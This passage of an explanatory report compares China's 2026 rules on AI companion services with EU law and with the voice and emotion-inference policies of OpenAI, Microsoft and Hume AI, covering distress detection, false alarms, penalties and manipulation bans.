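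The measures also ban psychological manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions against their interests. Unlike the EU's ban on manipulation, this one doesn't explicitly require significant harm. But it probably wouldn't cover a shopping assistant that persuades tired customers to buy overpriced kettles, because the assistant doesn't provide continuing emotional interaction.

Duan and colleagues say that the measures target improper manipulation through simulated emotion, not emotional expression, so an AI companion is still allowed to laugh or sound sympathetic. They also argue that text and voice companions can encourage more emotional projection than ones with a body or a face, because users have more room to imagine whom they are talking to. This is an argument, not a finding, but it is a reason not to assume that a voice without an avatar is safer.

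### Must Chinese providers assess users' emotions?

The draft would have required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service. The final measures dropped that wording but still require providers to identify safety risks to users promptly. When providers discover extreme emotions, they must respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If a user is clearly in danger of suicide or is facing a serious financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

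So the measures don't explicitly require providers to assess everyone's emotions, but a provider that made no attempt to detect distress would struggle to comply. *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua on the day the measures took effect, described them as requiring platforms to detect emotional distress.

Providers can look for signs of distress in a user's words rather than the sound of their voice, and can estimate dependence from the length and frequency of conversations. EU law doesn't treat the analysis of written text as emotion recognition, so a provider could use this approach for a text companion in both places.

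The EU and China give developers of voice companions different incentives about analysing users' tone. In the EU, a companion that did this would probably count as high-risk, which gives its developer a reason to ignore how users sound, while in China the developer has a reason to listen for signs of trouble. But the two sets of rules rarely contradict each other outright, because the EU's ban on inferring emotion applies to work and education, which the Chinese measures mostly exclude.

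False alarms are the more practical problem. Suppose a companion service has 100,000 users, and 100 of them are in serious distress. Software that detects 90% of those people and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 90 people who need help and 999 who don't. Offering those 999 a kind word would do little harm, but a call to someone's mother could reveal something they had told only the chatbot. The measures reduce this risk by requiring such contact only when the danger is clear.

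In a 2026 article, the Chinese legal scholars Dong and Wang argue that the measures define vulnerable groups too narrowly, and suggest taking people's mental state into account. The measures give special protection to children and older people. For example, providers may not offer children virtual partners or relatives. A lonely 40-year-old is covered only by the general rules. But protecting people according to their mental state would require companies to find out more about it, which could make the service more intrusive.

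The fines are small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which applies only when a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. Other laws may impose larger penalties, and the authorities can order a provider to stop offering the service, which would matter more to a large company than a fine.

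The rules may already have affected what companies offer. Xinhua reported that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three major Chinese AI platforms, had recently announced they were suspending their AI agent features. CNA's *'Like my lover'* (2026) described users saying goodbye to their AI companions. A rule meant to prevent unhealthy attachment can hurt people who are already attached if companies respond by withdrawing the service. The measures require providers to announce a closure in advance when they can, which would reduce that harm by giving users time to prepare.

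### What companies forbid their own systems to do

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, says the company intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This rules out making a voice more affectionate merely to keep people talking. But OpenAI decides which time is beneficial, and outsiders can't easily check whether it has kept the promise.

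The early 2025 version of the Model Spec gave more specific instructions on style. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the default manner as warm, empathetic and helpful, and mentioned guidance for voice conversations. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, also lists a rule to always use the selected preset voice, which limits whom the model can sound like but not how much emotion it can express.

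According to OpenAI, the Model Spec also covers incomplete instructions, where the model may have to fill in the details. For tone of voice, leaving the model some judgement may work better than a fixed rule about warmth, since the same gentle tone can comfort one user and encourage another to stay up all night talking. That judgement also makes violations harder to identify, though OpenAI's tests of emotional reliance provide some check.

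OpenAI has separate rules about what its models may infer from audio. In its 2024 safety report for GPT-4o, the company said it had trained the model not to identify people by their voices and to refuse requests to guess traits such as a speaker's intelligence or religion. The model could still answer questions about a speaker's accent, but cautiously. Emotion wasn't among the traits OpenAI listed as off limits, and a voice assistant that ignored distress would be less useful.

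OpenAI holds its customers to something close to the EU's ban. Its October 2025 usage policies prohibit inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An American employer that uses OpenAI's models to infer its employees' emotions may therefore be breaking its contract with OpenAI, even though US law allows the practice. But the employees can't enforce that contract, and they may never find out about the violation.

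Other companies have set different limits. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire software that inferred emotions from faces, partly because experts don't agree on what emotions are. Hume AI sells software that detects emotional expression in voices and relies on customers to use it well. It has endorsed guidelines that oppose using the software for manipulation or deception. This approach allows helpful uses, such as noticing that a caller is frightened, but it protects people only if somebody checks how customers use the software.
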